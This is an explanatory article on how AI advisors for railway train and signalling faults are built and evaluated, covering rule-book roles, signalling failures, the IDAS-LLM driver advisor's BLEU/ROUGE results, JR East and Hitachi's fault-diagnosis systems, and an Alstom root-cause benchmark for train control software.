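# Testing AI advisors on railway faults: simulated scenarios, metrics and failure modes

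## What does an AI advisor do when a train or signal fails?

An AI advisor for railway faults is a computer system that recommends a procedure when a train or a piece of signalling has failed. A member of staff describes the fault, the system returns a set of steps, and the person carries them out or rejects them. The system does not control brakes, points or signals. Recent designs combine a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, with the rule book and type-specific manuals that staff must already follow. The rule book contains a railway's binding operating instructions and is issued in dated versions. The manuals each cover fault handling for one class of train or one kind of equipment.

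Luo, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *A Driver Advisory System Based on Large Language Model for High-Speed Train*, argue for such a system by describing an incident on a Chinese high-speed train. The driver was accelerating towards a neutral section, a short stretch of unpowered overhead line between two supply areas, which trains must reach fast enough to coast across. When a traction loss warning appeared, the driver told the on-board mechanic at once and needed to hear back before deciding whether to keep accelerating. The mechanic was busy with the fault and did not answer in time, and the train stopped inside the neutral section.

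Luo and colleagues describe this incident in a few sentences, without a date or place, so it can only serve as an illustration. It is a useful one because the driver needed only a quick yes or no about accelerating, from somebody entitled to give it, and not an explanation of why traction had failed. A computer can look up what the manual recommends, but the railway's rules determine whether a driver may act on that without the mechanic.

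### Who decides what

On Chinese high-speed trains, an on-board mechanic monitors the trainset and handles its faults while the driver drives. Elsewhere, the driver may get this help by telephone. When a train would not move from Bletchley station, north of London, on 26 June 2025, its driver tried the usual restarts and then rang a maintenance controller at Siemens, which maintains the fleet. *Derailment at Denbigh Hall South Junction, near Bletchley, Buckinghamshire* (2026), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the call.

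RSSB's *Train stopped by train failure* (2026), a module of Britain's national Rule Book, requires the driver of a failed train to tell the signaller immediately. If the train needs rescuing, the two of them agree its exact location, the type of assisting train, the direction that train will come from, and that the failed train will stay where it is. The driver may not then move it, even if the fault is cleared, until help arrives or everyone concerned has agreed something else, because the assisting train is about to enter the same stretch of line. That train travels at caution, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), and may pass a red signal if necessary.

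The signaller, called a dispatcher in many countries, controls train movements from a signal box or control centre, and only the signaller can let a driver past a red signal. Controllers manage the service as a whole, which includes finding rescue trains, cancelling services and weighing up ways to clear the line. At Bletchley, a controller at Network Rail, which owns the track, offered two ways of recovering the train. The signalling shift manager chose one, and the train operator's control room then asked the driver whether they were willing to do it. Field technicians test and repair the equipment. Under *Degraded situations (DEG)*, part of the handbook for drivers from the European rail agency (ERA), the infrastructure manager determines whether a fault in trackside equipment affects safe operation.

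Electric railways add one more person, the electrical control operator, who can switch off the overhead supply. Transport for London's *Elizabeth Line Central Operating Section Rule Book* (2024) warns that an emergency switch-off does not mean that trains have stopped running. Different people control the power and the movement of trains, so stopping the trains has to be arranged separately.

Railway procedures assign each action to a particular role, which both British rule books print in the margin beside the instruction. An AI advisor's answer is therefore wrong if it lists the correct actions but assigns one to the wrong person, even if every word comes from the rules.

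### What keeps trains apart

Trains need a long distance to stop and cannot steer around obstacles. Railways therefore divide a line into sections and normally allow only one train into a section at a time. A train may run only to the end of its movement authority, which is permission to proceed to a stated point. Under the EU law definition in ERA's *End of authority passed without permission*, that point can be a signal at danger, a limit set by an automatic protection system, a location given by staff verbally or in writing, a stop board or a hand signal.

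Equipment called the interlocking automatically keeps a signal at red unless the points ahead are set correctly for the route and no other train has a conflicting route. On 19 June 2026, south of Bedford, a fault in a train's warning system applied the brakes and stopped the train unexpectedly (Railnews, 2026). The signal behind it changed to red automatically, according to The Nightly's *Bedford train crash* (2026). But the next train passed the red signal and ran into the first, killing the driver of the second train and injuring more than 160 passengers. Investigators have established that the second train passed the signal at 58 mph and then accelerated, according to White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*, and they are still examining why.

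The warning system had at least failed in the way its designers intended. Fail-safe equipment is designed so that a broken wire or lost power supply produces the restrictive state, with signals red, brakes on and traction off. ERA's glossary entry *Right side failure* defines the term as a failure that does not reduce the protection the signalling system normally gives. A signal stuck at red is a common example. The *Event Notification Quick Reference Guide* from ARTC, an Australian track operator, describes a wrong-side failure as one in which a system designed on the fail-safe principle fails to an unsafe state.

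The worst British example is Clapham Junction in 1988. A redundant wire, left loose during resignalling work, touched other circuitry, and a signal that should have been red showed proceed. The collision killed 35 people. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) covers it alongside later failures, some in software. On the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in 2017, a signalling computer restarted without loading its temporary speed restrictions, and four trains ran over the line without receiving them. RAIB is also examining a wrong-side failure near Welshpool on 15 September 2026, which involved the European Train Control System (ETCS), a system that sends movement authorities to a screen in the cab.

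After a right-side failure, the user knows that something is wrong and can describe it to an AI advisor, but after a wrong-side failure the display may look normal apart from a small oddity. At Wingfield in Derbyshire in October 2022, staff disconnected and reconnected a signal during overnight track work, and its red and yellow lights then showed incorrectly. RAIB's *Wrong side signalling failure at Wingfield* records that the driver of an empty train, travelling at 110 mph on green signals, came to a red one with no room to stop. An advisor that trusted the report "the last signal was green" would be basing its advice on the faulty indication. ARTC's guide calls for the local signalling team to respond immediately when a wrong-side failure is suspected, and leaves confirmation to an engineer.

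### Diagnosis, repair and movement

A right-side failure leaves trains protected and the line shut. To get traffic moving again, staff must do by instruction what the equipment normally does automatically, under rules known as degraded working. The simplest form is a spoken authority to pass a red signal. Sydney Trains' *NSG 608 Passing signals at STOP* (2022) requires a signaller to get whatever information is available about the condition of the line ahead before giving this authority for an absolute signal. Britain uses a method called extended block working for longer signalling failures.

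So during a single fault, an advisor may have to work out what has gone wrong, how to repair it or get round it, and how trains may move in the meantime. The Bletchley failure involved all three.

The driver and the maintenance controller failed to diagnose the fault. When the driver demanded power, the brakes would not fully release, and nothing in the cab showed why. A contact had failed inside the driver's reminder appliance, a switch that cuts traction so that nobody sets off without checking the signal ahead. The driver had turned the switch off and its light had gone out, but the train's circuits behaved as though it were still on. For about an hour the driver tried checks and resets, including a complete isolation of the batteries. For most of that time the controller was on the telephone and passengers were pulling alarm handles. At 11:42 the controller declared the train a failure.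 Later tests showed that a sealed isolation switch in the same cab would have restored power. Nobody had thought of using it, and the controller's documents contained no prompt to try it.

Up to this point the fault had cost time and some missed connections. The train was standing still in a platform.

The train could still run north to a depot from its other cab, but a damaged road-rail vehicle stood on the only signalled route out. The signalling staff decided to send it north along a line meant for southbound trains. The signaller authorised the driver to pass the red signal at the end of the platform. From there the train had to travel, in RAIB's words, "without the protection normally afforded by the signalling interlocking". The shift manager had proposed crossing to the northbound line at a set of switch diamond points, where two tracks cross but a train cannot switch from one to the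 other. Two signallers and the shift manager checked the path, but none of them saw that it was impossible. The train set off just before 12:25 and derailed at 15 mph just after 12:27. Nobody was hurt, but the slow lines were closed for three days.

An hour of unsuccessful diagnosis had harmed no one, but the movement went wrong in about two minutes. In normal working, if a signaller tries to send a train over badly set points or into an occupied section, the interlocking holds the signal at red. In degraded working, the same mistake reaches the driver as an instruction, and the driver's eyesight is the last defence. If a stationary train had been there instead of the switch diamond, the result would have been a collision. Advice about movement therefore carries the greatest collision risk of the three. This ranking is based on how the protection works, not on accident statistics.

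Bad repairs can kill people, and the Clapham Junction accident began with a wiring error. But a repair is normally tested before trains rely on it, which gives the railway a chance to find the error. Sometimes that testing is incomplete. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, according to RAIB's summary, an interruption led staff to overlook part of the testing on a replacement point machine, and a train derailed there nine months later.

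Advice on one of the three questions can also affect the others. While fault-finding at Bletchley, the driver had isolated several safety systems in the south cab on the maintenance controller's instructions. Later, when the train was to be driven from the north cab, the brakes would not release until a colleague had reset them. The isolations did no harm during diagnosis but then kept the train from moving. Any test of an AI advisor has to account for such interactions, but it should still report the three kinds of advice separately. A single mark for "fault handling" that combines explaining diagnostic codes with advising on permission to pass a red signal could look respectable even if the advisor was failing at the second task, the only one that can cause a collision within minutes.

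The rules do not cover every situation. RAIB observed that the Rule Book did not cover a wrong-direction movement that starts at a red signal, so the signaller was unintentionally outside the rules from the first instruction. In such a case, the best an advisor can do is tell the user to stop, get the missing information, or refer the decision to a named person.

### What a language model adds

Drivers have used computer advisory systems for years, mostly for speed recommendations. These driver advisory systems use the timetable, the route and the train's behaviour to calculate the speed profile that uses the least energy or keeps the best time, then show it to the driver. A review by Luo and colleagues found that work on these systems concentrates on energy and punctuality. The recommended speed applies within a movement authority that the train already has, so a poor recommendation will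 usually waste electricity or delay the train by a minute. Advice about a fault is instead a sequence of actions described in words, given when the normal protection may be missing.

A language model produces those words by predicting what comes next, which its developers trained it to do on an enormous amount of text. It builds an answer one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it, without looking anything up in a rule book. If the training text held a great deal about trains in general but little about one particular class, the answer may read fluently and still include a hallucination, an invented step that belongs to a different train or to no train at all.

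Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of specialist material, typically questions paired with example answers. It makes railway terms and content more likely to appear in the output. But it gives the user no source to check, and the model's knowledge stays fixed until someone trains it again, which is a problem when railway rules change. Until December 2025, British signallers dealt with unplanned signalling failures under instructions called emergency special working. Then RSSB's *Passing a signal at danger or an end of authority* (2025) came into force and replaced them with extended block working. A model fine-tuned on the earlier issue could still recommend emergency special working, using correct railway terminology.

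Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) deals with part of this by searching the documents before writing an answer. The developers cut the manuals and rules into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and can name the document it used. When a manual goes out of date, the developers only need to replace the file. The search can still return the manual for the wrong class of train, and the model can still leave out a line when it summarizes the right one. Luo and colleagues' system combines fine-tuning with RAG.

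A driver enters a diagnostic code or describes what the cab shows, and the advisor returns a few steps with a reference. Other designs work more like a search engine. The tool in *信号設備における AI を活用した輸送安定性向上に向けた取り組み* (2022), an announcement by the Japanese railway JR East, gives the controller a ranked list of similar past faults with their causes and remedies.

Staff can already search the rules without an AI advisor. RSSB's *What is the Rule Book app?* describes a phone and tablet version that works offline and notifies users of amendments. The app shows each rule as written, and the reader has to find the right one and apply it. An AI advisor finds the rule and rewords it, which saves time when staff are under pressure, but it can also pick the wrong rule or misstate the right one.

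An AI advisor also depends on what people tell it and what others have written down. The driver at Bletchley would have reported that the reminder switch was off, which was true as far as anyone in the cab could tell. The maintenance controller's own fault-finding documents left out the one step that would have moved the train, so a RAG system loaded with them would not have found it.

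## What did a test of an advisor for high-speed train drivers show?

Luo and colleagues tested a system they named IDAS-LLM, after "Intelligent Driver Advisory System", on 300 questions from a question bank for high-speed drivers. They scored its answers by how many words they shared with reference answers. Training on railway texts and adding a document search both raised the scores. They also typed in descriptions of traction and sensor faults and published the replies, in which the system found the manual for the right train. Neither test measured how often the recommended procedure was correct.

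### How the team built it

The team started with the syllabus of China's qualification exam for train drivers and collected matching laws, operating regulations and technical texts, about 776,000 tokens in all. A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, roughly one or two Chinese characters. The technical texts, which the team labelled "railway expertise", include the emergency manuals for train faults.

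Fine-tuning needs example questions and answers, and hardly any existed for railways, so the team had another language model write them. They split the texts at clause and chapter headings and gave each piece to Qwen-14B-Chat, a general Chinese model, which wrote questions about the piece and used it to answer them. After removing duplicates and missing or invalid answers, the team had about 10,100 question-answer pairs. They don't mention having a driver or mechanic check the pairs.

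Legal texts are heavily overrepresented in the pairs. They made up 18% of the source material but produced 45% of the pairs, about one for every 30 tokens. The expertise texts made up 34% of the material but produced only 25% of the pairs, one for every 106 tokens. The model therefore trained more on legal texts than on expertise texts, although a driver with a traction warning needs the manuals far more than the statutes.

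The team chose ChatGLM3-6B for the advisor, a model with six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Of four candidates with fewer than ten billion parameters, it had the best published results on two general exams in Chinese. It scored 69 on one of them, C-Eval, and the runner-up scored 59.6.

The team fine-tuned it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. LoRA replaces a large table of numbers inside the model, W, with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow table and A a short, wide one. BA has the same dimensions as W, but B and A together contain far fewer numbers. In IDAS-LLM the correction contained two million numbers, or 0.03% of the model. The team trained it on 80% of the pairs, going through them ten times on a single graphics card, and kept the rest for validation.

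The fine-tuned model could answer railway questions, but Luo and colleagues found that it still hallucinated some details. This is a serious weakness in a fault advisor because fault procedures consist largely of details, such as which switch to turn and how long to wait before a reset.

They therefore added retrieval. They split the railway texts into chunks of 500 tokens, labelled each chunk with its source document and stored it in a searchable database. When they compared several chunk sizes, longer chunks brought in irrelevant text and shorter ones lost context. The team acknowledges that cutting at a fixed length can break a sentence in two. It could also separate the last step of a procedure from the others.

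When a driver asks a question, the fine-tuned model first drafts an answer from its training alone. The system also searches the database for the five chunks closest in meaning to the question. If their similarity to the question meets a preset threshold, the model receives the question, the chunks and its own draft, and writes a revised answer that names the documents. Otherwise, the system treats the chunks as irrelevant and shows the driver the draft.

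This fallback is the weakest part of the design. The system uses it when the fault is unusual, the manual is missing from the database or the driver has described the problem badly. The driver still gets a procedure, but it is written from memory by a model that is known to invent details. The only warning is that the answer has no reference, which a driver in a hurry may not notice. Luo and colleagues do not report the threshold or how often the system used the fallback during the tests. The threshold also does little to exclude a chunk about the right fault on the wrong train, since its wording would closely resemble the question.

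Other developers have handled missing evidence more cautiously. *采用知识增强大语言模型的输电线路故障处置智能辅助决策方法*, by 周, 刘 and colleagues at State Grid, China's main electricity network company, describes an advisor for power-line faults. When the advisor finds too little evidence or conflicting evidence, it gives a conservative prompt or calls for human review. They report hallucinations in 2.9% of answers, 8.5 percentage points fewer than with a search by meaning alone. They also changed the search, so the cautious rule cannot account for the whole reduction. In a train cab, a similar advisor would tell the driver that the manuals contain no match and that the mechanic must decide.

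### The 300 questions

The question bank contained 2,462 single-choice, multiple-choice and true/false questions. The team had Qwen-14B-Chat rewrite them as open questions, each with a prose reference answer that combined the question with its solution. They then took 100 questions each on law, regulations and expertise. With the original questions, they could have reported the percentage that IDAS-LLM got right.

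They scored the answers with two text-overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE. BLEU measures how much of the answer's wording also occurs in the reference. ROUGE measures how much of the reference's wording occurs in the answer, and ROUGE-1 does this by counting single words. Both metrics run from 0 to 1, and neither measures whether the answer is true.

| System | ROUGE-1, law | ROUGE-1, regulations | ROUGE-1, expertise | BLEU, law | BLEU, regulations | BLEU, expertise |
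|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B, untuned | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2-7B, untuned | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, fine-tuned | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.40 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Fine-tuning more than doubled BLEU in every category, from 0.06 to 0.21 on law, 0.06 to 0.14 on regulations and 0.03 to 0.10 on expertise. Some of this gain is probably stylistic, because Qwen-14B-Chat wrote the training answers and also phrased the reference answers, so fine-tuning taught ChatGLM3-6B to write like the references. Answer length also affects BLEU, which drops when an answer runs well past the reference, and the team names length as one reason the scores were low overall. ROUGE-1, which should suffer less from long answers, rose only from 0.44 to 0.47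 on law. A model that had only learned to give short, exam-like answers would show much the same pattern. The larger ROUGE-1 gain on expertise, from 0.30 to 0.38, is better evidence that the model learned railway vocabulary.

In the abstract, Luo and colleagues say fine-tuning improved answer accuracy by an average of 10%. The figure matches the mean of the three BLEU gains, which were 0.15, 0.08 and 0.07. The researchers did not count correct answers, so the figure does not mean ten more correct answers in every hundred, though a railway manager could easily read it that way.

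The comparison with Qwen2-7B leaves it unclear whether fine-tuning was worthwhile. This general model of similar size had no railway training from the team, yet it beat the fine-tuned model on ROUGE-1 for law (0.54 against 0.47) and regulations (0.47 against 0.39), and came within 0.01 on expertise. By that metric, switching to Qwen2-7B would have improved results more than fine-tuning did in two categories and almost as much in the third. Luo and colleagues suggest that the general models had already learned the laws and regulations in their original training. The fine-tuned model scored far higher on BLEU, but the shared style would also affect that metric most.

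The team added document retrieval only to the fine-tuned model. To settle the matter, they would have needed to add it to the untuned models too. With retrieval, the fine-tuned model's ROUGE-1 on regulations rose from 0.39 to 0.50, slightly ahead of Qwen2-7B without retrieval, but it still trailed on law.

Retrieval helped much less in the other two categories, raising ROUGE-1 by 0.02 in each. The team attributes the difference to the regulations being the largest body of text, which gave the search more to find. The small gain for expertise is disappointing for a fault advisor, because that category contains the emergency manuals. The test used only 100 questions and reported no margin of error, so a gain of 0.02 could be chance. The team also seems to have chosen the 500-token chunk size using the same questions, which would inflate the retrieval scores a little.

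### The simulated faults

Chinese high-speed train drivers must pass theory exams and then a practical assessment, after training on simulators that reproduce emergencies. The 300 questions resemble the theory exam. In the fault cases, someone typed in a fault description and the system displayed an answer, with no simulator involved.

The team varied the fault descriptions. For traction loss, they entered three cases with different diagnostic codes on the CR400AF, one of China's Fuxing high-speed trains. They then compared the advice for that train with the advice for the CRH3C and CRH380B(L), which derive from a Siemens design. For sensors, they entered speed-sensor and axle-temperature faults on the CR400AF, and compared a speed-sensor fault on that train with one on the CRH380B(L).

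Traction loss has many causes, each with its own code, and drivers cannot easily remember how to handle them all. Luo and colleagues report that, in the cases they show, IDAS-LLM retrieved the matching manual and summarised it. So the search could distinguish between similar manuals, at least when the description included the right details.

The team gives no score for how often the resulting procedure was correct in the fault cases. They judged the answers themselves, calling the advice on the CR400AF "satisfactory", and no independent grader checked the steps against the manuals. They report no repeated runs, although a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The demonstrations include only about nine answers, on faults that the team chose as typical. Even if the faults had been chosen at random, a system that mishandled one in four would get all nine right about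 one time in thirteen.

Finding the right document does not guarantee a good answer. *SuSi-RAG* (2026), a paper on a maintenance advisor at the manufacturer Bosch, reports a trial in which the system's retrieval accuracy was 96.2%, while experts rated the quality of its answers at 84.1%. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. The advisor then handled more than 10,000 interactions during eight months on a production line, with a confirmed error rate of 3.75%. That rate is a minimum because it excludes unconfirmed errors. A mechanic could have produced a comparable figure for IDAS-LLM by checking each step of its answers against the manual.

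The train's state also never changed during the demonstrations. Its speed did not fall, no second alarm appeared, and no failed reset forced the driver to try something else. The team also did not describe the train as being near a neutral section, although an incident at one had prompted the project. Advice for the driver in that incident would have depended on the train's speed, the distance left and the remaining traction, which IDAS-LLM would have only if the driver typed them in.

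Real faults can arrive together. *面向高效运维的高速动车组HMI(人机接口)故障显示界面优化及验证*, a Chinese paper on cab displays, describes how a fault can flood a high-speed train's screen with codes and hide the important alarm. The paper's redesigned display ranks alarms, groups those with a common cause and lets staff look up a code's meaning and handling in a built-in fault dictionary. Average handling time for maintenance staff fell by about 25%. A lookup like this returns stored text instead of composing an answer, so it would be a natural baseline for IDAS-LLM, but Luo and colleagues compared their system only with other language models.

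The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning and retrieval cannot guarantee that every answer is accurate, and that text advice may distract the driver. They also want to make the system more accurate while keeping it fast enough for real-time use, but they give no response times. IDAS-LLM has to write two answers, a draft and a revision, whenever it finds relevant documents. 王, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *基于知识检索增强的铁路应急处置策略智能生成方法*, report an average of 9.6 seconds per answer for a different railway emergency system. A train at 350 km/h covers more than 900 metres in that time, before the driver has started reading. Many Chinese high-speed trains have a single driver on shift, who would have to type the question and read the reply while watching the line.

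### Newer models and later work

The scores are now out of date. ChatGLM3-6B dates from October 2023 and could take in about 8,000 tokens at once, according to ApX's catalogue entry *ChatGLM3-6B*. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported in August that its successor, GLM-5.3, has 753 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as ChatGLM3-6B, and a limit of one million tokens. By November the developer had added visual understanding in GLM-5.4, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

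The team's entire collection of laws, regulations and manuals would fit within that limit. An advisor built today could therefore read whole manuals instead of five fragments, and would no longer miss a step because a chunk ended too early. It would still have to pick the right procedure out of several similar ones. A new test would be needed to measure how well it did this, since neither the successes nor the failures of a small model from 2023 are a good guide.

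Luo and colleagues do not appear to have published a follow-up, but others at Beijing Jiaotong University, where most of the team worked, have studied related problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues worked on knowledge graphs for high-speed train faults, which the IDAS-LLM team had proposed as future work. These graphs store facts as explicit links, for instance between a code, a train class and a remedy.

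In *RailVQA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test for automatic train operation from questions about images of the track ahead. It does not cover fault advice, but they checked their machine-written test material more carefully. A model generated the questions and answers, and people then reviewed all 1,168 video-based items and a sample of 1,000 from the 20,000 based on still images. More than 95% of the sample passed.

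Two other Chinese projects dealt with emergency plans rather than support for drivers. *高铁应急调度处置方案的大语言模型检索增强生成方法* describes a retrieval system for high-speed rail dispatchers that uses a knowledge base built from their emergency response guidelines.

The system from 王 and colleagues scored 0.966 for relevance to the question, falling to 0.901 in complex events. It scored 0.880 for faithfulness, which normally means the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. By that definition, the retrieved text did not support about one statement in eight.

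## How have advisors for signal, door and control-system faults been tested?

JR East, which runs trains in Tokyo and across eastern Japan, has used an AI advisor for signal faults in daily work since spring 2023. The results that the company and its supplier Hitachi have published concern speed, mainly that a repair took about one hour with the advisor instead of about two. Researchers have measured how often other advisors were right, using logs from train software, simulated defects in points and records of metro door failures. Those tests used stored or simulated data, so nobody had to carry out a repair based on the answers.

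### A two-hour repair in one hour

A railway signal depends on a series of devices along the line, including transformers, cables and the rails. When a signal fails at JR East, technicians on site follow the manual and check these devices one by one until they narrow down the cause. A controller in a central office directs them. This controller looks after equipment, while a separate signaller moves the trains.

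Hitachi's *JR東日本と、AIを活用した鉄道設備の復旧対応支援システムを実用化* (2022) describes a trial of the advisor on track-circuit faults, which began in March 2020. A track circuit detects electrically whether a train is on a section of line. If it wrongly registers a train, the signal protecting that section stays at red, which is a right-side failure.

JR East and Hitachi won an award from Japan's transport ministry for the system. According to the award sheet, it reads the running log that controllers already kept during each repair, compares it with 17 years of track-circuit faults and lists the 100 most similar ones, with keywords highlighted. It then ranks the causes and remedies recorded in those cases. The similarity calculation accounts for how rare an event is, so the list can include unusual faults that a controller has never seen. The sheet calls the advisor "AI指令長", roughly "AI chief controller", a title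 that might encourage junior staff to defer to it.

JR East published a mock-up of the screen. In the example, a signal fails at 10:15, and technicians later measure 0.3 volts and no current at a transformer, then 0.2 volts and 1 amp at the rails. The three most similar past faults have different causes: a faulty transformer in 2009, a piece of metal touching the rails in 2015 and a short-circuited cable in 2020. Technicians would have to go to a different place and do a different job for each cause.

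The companies could test their systems on old faults with a confirmed cause by hiding the cause and counting how often the system ranked it first or among the top three. JR East has 17 years of suitable records, but neither company's announcement includes such a count.

The two companies also describe the time saving differently. Hitachi says the trial confirmed that the repair time for a fault fell from about two hours to about one. JR East, which had announced the system earlier the same month, says the figure came from a simulation. If both companies mean the same result, as seems likely, staff replayed a past fault and estimated how quickly they could have dealt with it using the advisor's suggestions, rather than timing a live repair.

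Replaying old faults can be a good test, but neither company says how many faults it replayed or whether it first removed them from the database. If a fault was still there, the closest match would have been the fault itself, with its cause attached. The estimate also depends on how much time was allowed for checking wrong suggestions, which neither company reports.

Controllers in JR East's control room used the advisor during the trial, and Hitachi reports that they rated its suggestions highly. The ratings are useful evidence that the list of suggestions suited their work, but weaker evidence of its accuracy, because a controller may well value a list that puts the true cause fifth.

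JR East says the advisor entered regular service in March 2023, while Hitachi says April. The advisor covered only part of the signalling equipment on the conventional lines around Tokyo, so JR East could have compared similar faults with and without it. JR East's later announcements still give an expected saving rather than a measured one.

Repair time partly reflects whether the advisor is correct, because technicians given the wrong cause go to the wrong device and the delay grows. But a repair that finished early because someone skipped a test would also look like a success. At Dalwhinnie in Scotland, a train derailed nine months after incomplete testing, so a repair-time figure would not have revealed the mistake.

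JR East's advisor also covers only diagnosis and repair. While technicians look for the fault, other staff decide whether and how trains may pass the red signal, so the trial provides no evidence about advice on train movements.

### From typed logs to radio calls

In June 2025 JR East announced a generative version, developed with the IT company BIPROGY. The system writes the log from controllers' radio calls with staff on site, so controllers no longer have to type it. A generative model analyses the log together with past cases, equipment descriptions and manuals, then displays a probable cause, a response and an expected recovery time. Staff can add new material every day, whereas in the older system the manufacturer loaded it at intervals.

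In JR East's example, a signal fails at 08:30, and at 09:10 a technician measures 10 volts and 1 amp at a transformer. The system predicts that staff will test a cable at 09:30 and find a short circuit in it at 09:45. It gives failed insulation as the cause, recommends switching to a spare circuit and predicts recovery at 10:50. This is much more specific than the older display, which showed the controller a range of past cases to compare. A single prediction with times is quicker to use, but controllers are probably also more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

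The earlier trial cannot show how well this version works, because the input, the analysis and the output have all changed. If the software transcribes "0.3 volts" as "3 volts", the analysis starts from a wrong measurement. A proper test would need recordings of real radio calls, with background noise and local place names, and someone to check the log against what people said.

The predicted recovery time also needs its own test, because controllers are meant to use it when deciding what to tell passengers about when services will restart. JR East could check its accuracy by comparing predicted times with actual ones, but it has not announced any such comparison.

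A change in the controller's own work may matter more. In JR East's diagram of the older system, the controller checks the AI's results against the manuals before instructing the technicians. In the diagram of the new system, the controller gives instructions based on the results, because the model has already taken the manuals into account. If controllers work as the diagram shows, they lose a separate check that could catch the AI misreading a manual. JR East's report on its digital strategy (2025) lists false information and over-reliance among the risks of generative AI. Its safeguards include staff training and a rule that employees make the final decision, though that rule protects the railway only if employees have the time and information to disagree with the AI.

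In the announcement, JR East also says it aims to cut recovery time by up to 50%, and expects to reach that figure in complex faults whose cause is hard to identify. It published this target and forecast before the system entered service, so the 50% is not a test result.

It is also unclear how much of this saving would be new. The digital strategy report compares the generative system with the traditional method, in which staff rely on know-how and manuals without AI. In 2022, JR East had already forecast that the older system would save about 50% compared with that method. The generative version might therefore save little additional time in an average fault, though it could still help more with difficult faults or spare controllers some typing.

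JR East also expects inexperienced staff using the new system to handle repairs as well as highly specialised colleagues. The company could easily test this by giving both groups the same faults and having some members of each work without the system, but it has not reported doing so.

JR East planned to introduce the system on the Shinkansen and on conventional lines around Tokyo by March 2026. The digital strategy report, which covers events up to December 2025, still describes the 50% saving as an expected result. In April 2026, JR East and JR West's *共創で進化する鉄道電気分野の「設備のスマートメンテナンス」や「工事業務の機械化・DX」* (2026) listed the sharing of generative recovery-support systems between the two railways as in progress. It contains no performance figures, so the technology may reach JR West before outsiders can judge how well it works at JR East.

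### One failure, many alarms

For their next trial, JR East and Hitachi chose a harder problem, faults in ATOS, the traffic control system for JR East's conventional lines around Tokyo. ATOS consists of many devices at many sites. When one fails and the manuals don't help, controllers have to consult specialist colleagues or the manufacturer's engineers.

Hitachi's *日立、JR東日本における輸送の安定性向上に向け、鉄道運行管理システムにて初めてAIエージェントを活用する共同検証に合意* (2025) describes a plan for Hitachi and JR East to run a joint trial from about September 2025. The companies would adapt a language model to traffic control using JR East's system specifications, Hitachi's equipment documents and the experience of staff. They would combine it with an AI agent, a program that works through a task in several steps. The agent would follow fault-handling scenarios modelled on how experts think. Hitachi also used ethnographers, who observe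 people at work, to collect know-how that experienced staff had never written down.

In the planned test, one of several linked devices at different sites fails. The devices connected to it all raise alarms on the controller's screen at the same time, and field staff then send in reports. The controller has to work out which device failed and how to restore it, which normally involves searching a very large set of manuals. The trial was to measure whether the agent reduced the time and effort this took.

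This is much closer to a real fault than the static descriptions that Luo and colleagues typed into their driver advisor. Most of the alarms are consequences of the failure, so an advisor cannot succeed by listing the standard remedy for each one. It also has to take in new reports as they arrive and perhaps abandon its first explanation.

Hitachi's plan does not specify when timing would end, which affects what a time saving would mean. An agent that quickly named the wrong device would score well if timing ended when the controller issued an instruction. If timing continued until ATOS was working again, the wrong answer would add time and lower the score.

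The developers built the agent around fault-handling scenarios taken from experts. If they also tested it on those scenarios, they learned whether it could reproduce known solutions, but not whether it could handle an unfamiliar failure. A fairer test would use faults that the developers had not seen while building the agent.

Hitachi's *Railway Systems* (2026), a review of projects published in May, reports that the trial is complete but gives no figures for time, effort or correct diagnoses. It says the companies intend to use the outcomes to improve the agents' accuracy, which suggests that the agents made some errors in the trial.

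All these figures and descriptions come from JR East and a company that sells the technology. Both know the equipment well but have reasons to publicise a success, and no independent evaluation appears to have been published.

### Tests with a known cause

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in Train Control Software*, Hermawan, Bucaioni and colleagues in Sweden measured correctness directly. They worked with the train manufacturer Alstom on the software that coordinates a train's traction, brakes and doors. Alstom tests this software on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the train's on-board systems. When a test fails, engineers spend a long time reading the log to find out why.

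The team gave 15 logs from failed tests to seven language models. Each model had to reason step by step, choose one of five causes (a wrong test set-up, a signal that did not respond in time, an outdated software fix, an aborted test, or "unknown") and suggest what to do next. Alstom's experts had already determined the right answer for each log. The team gave one point for an exact match and separately scored the reasoning from one to five for how well it agreed with the experts' reasoning.

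| Model | Correct causes, out of 15 | Average mark for reasoning, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 10 | 4.21 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 0324 | 5 | 3.73 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 5 | 3.13 |
| Aion-1.0 | 4 | 3.27 |
| QwB 32B | 4 | 3.67 |
| GPT o3-mini | 1 | 3.93 |

Gemini, the best model, found the right cause in 66.7% of the 15 logs, and the average across all seven models was 32.4%. Guessing at random among five causes would give three correct answers on average, and five or more about one time in six, so only Gemini did clearly better than guessing. With only 15 logs, its score is still imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 85%.

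The marks for reasoning are more worrying, because GPT o3-mini got only one cause right but had the second-highest average. An expert who read its explanations without knowing the true causes might have thought it was one of the better models.

Hermawan and colleagues describe a log that ended while the test was waiting up to ten seconds for a signal to change. A model concluded that the signal had failed to respond in time, and its explanation cited the correct signal and waiting period. But the log recorded no result for that step and a duration of zero for the whole test, which both pointed to an aborted test. In a log with a genuine timeout, the software had recorded that the step returned after 10,050 milliseconds.

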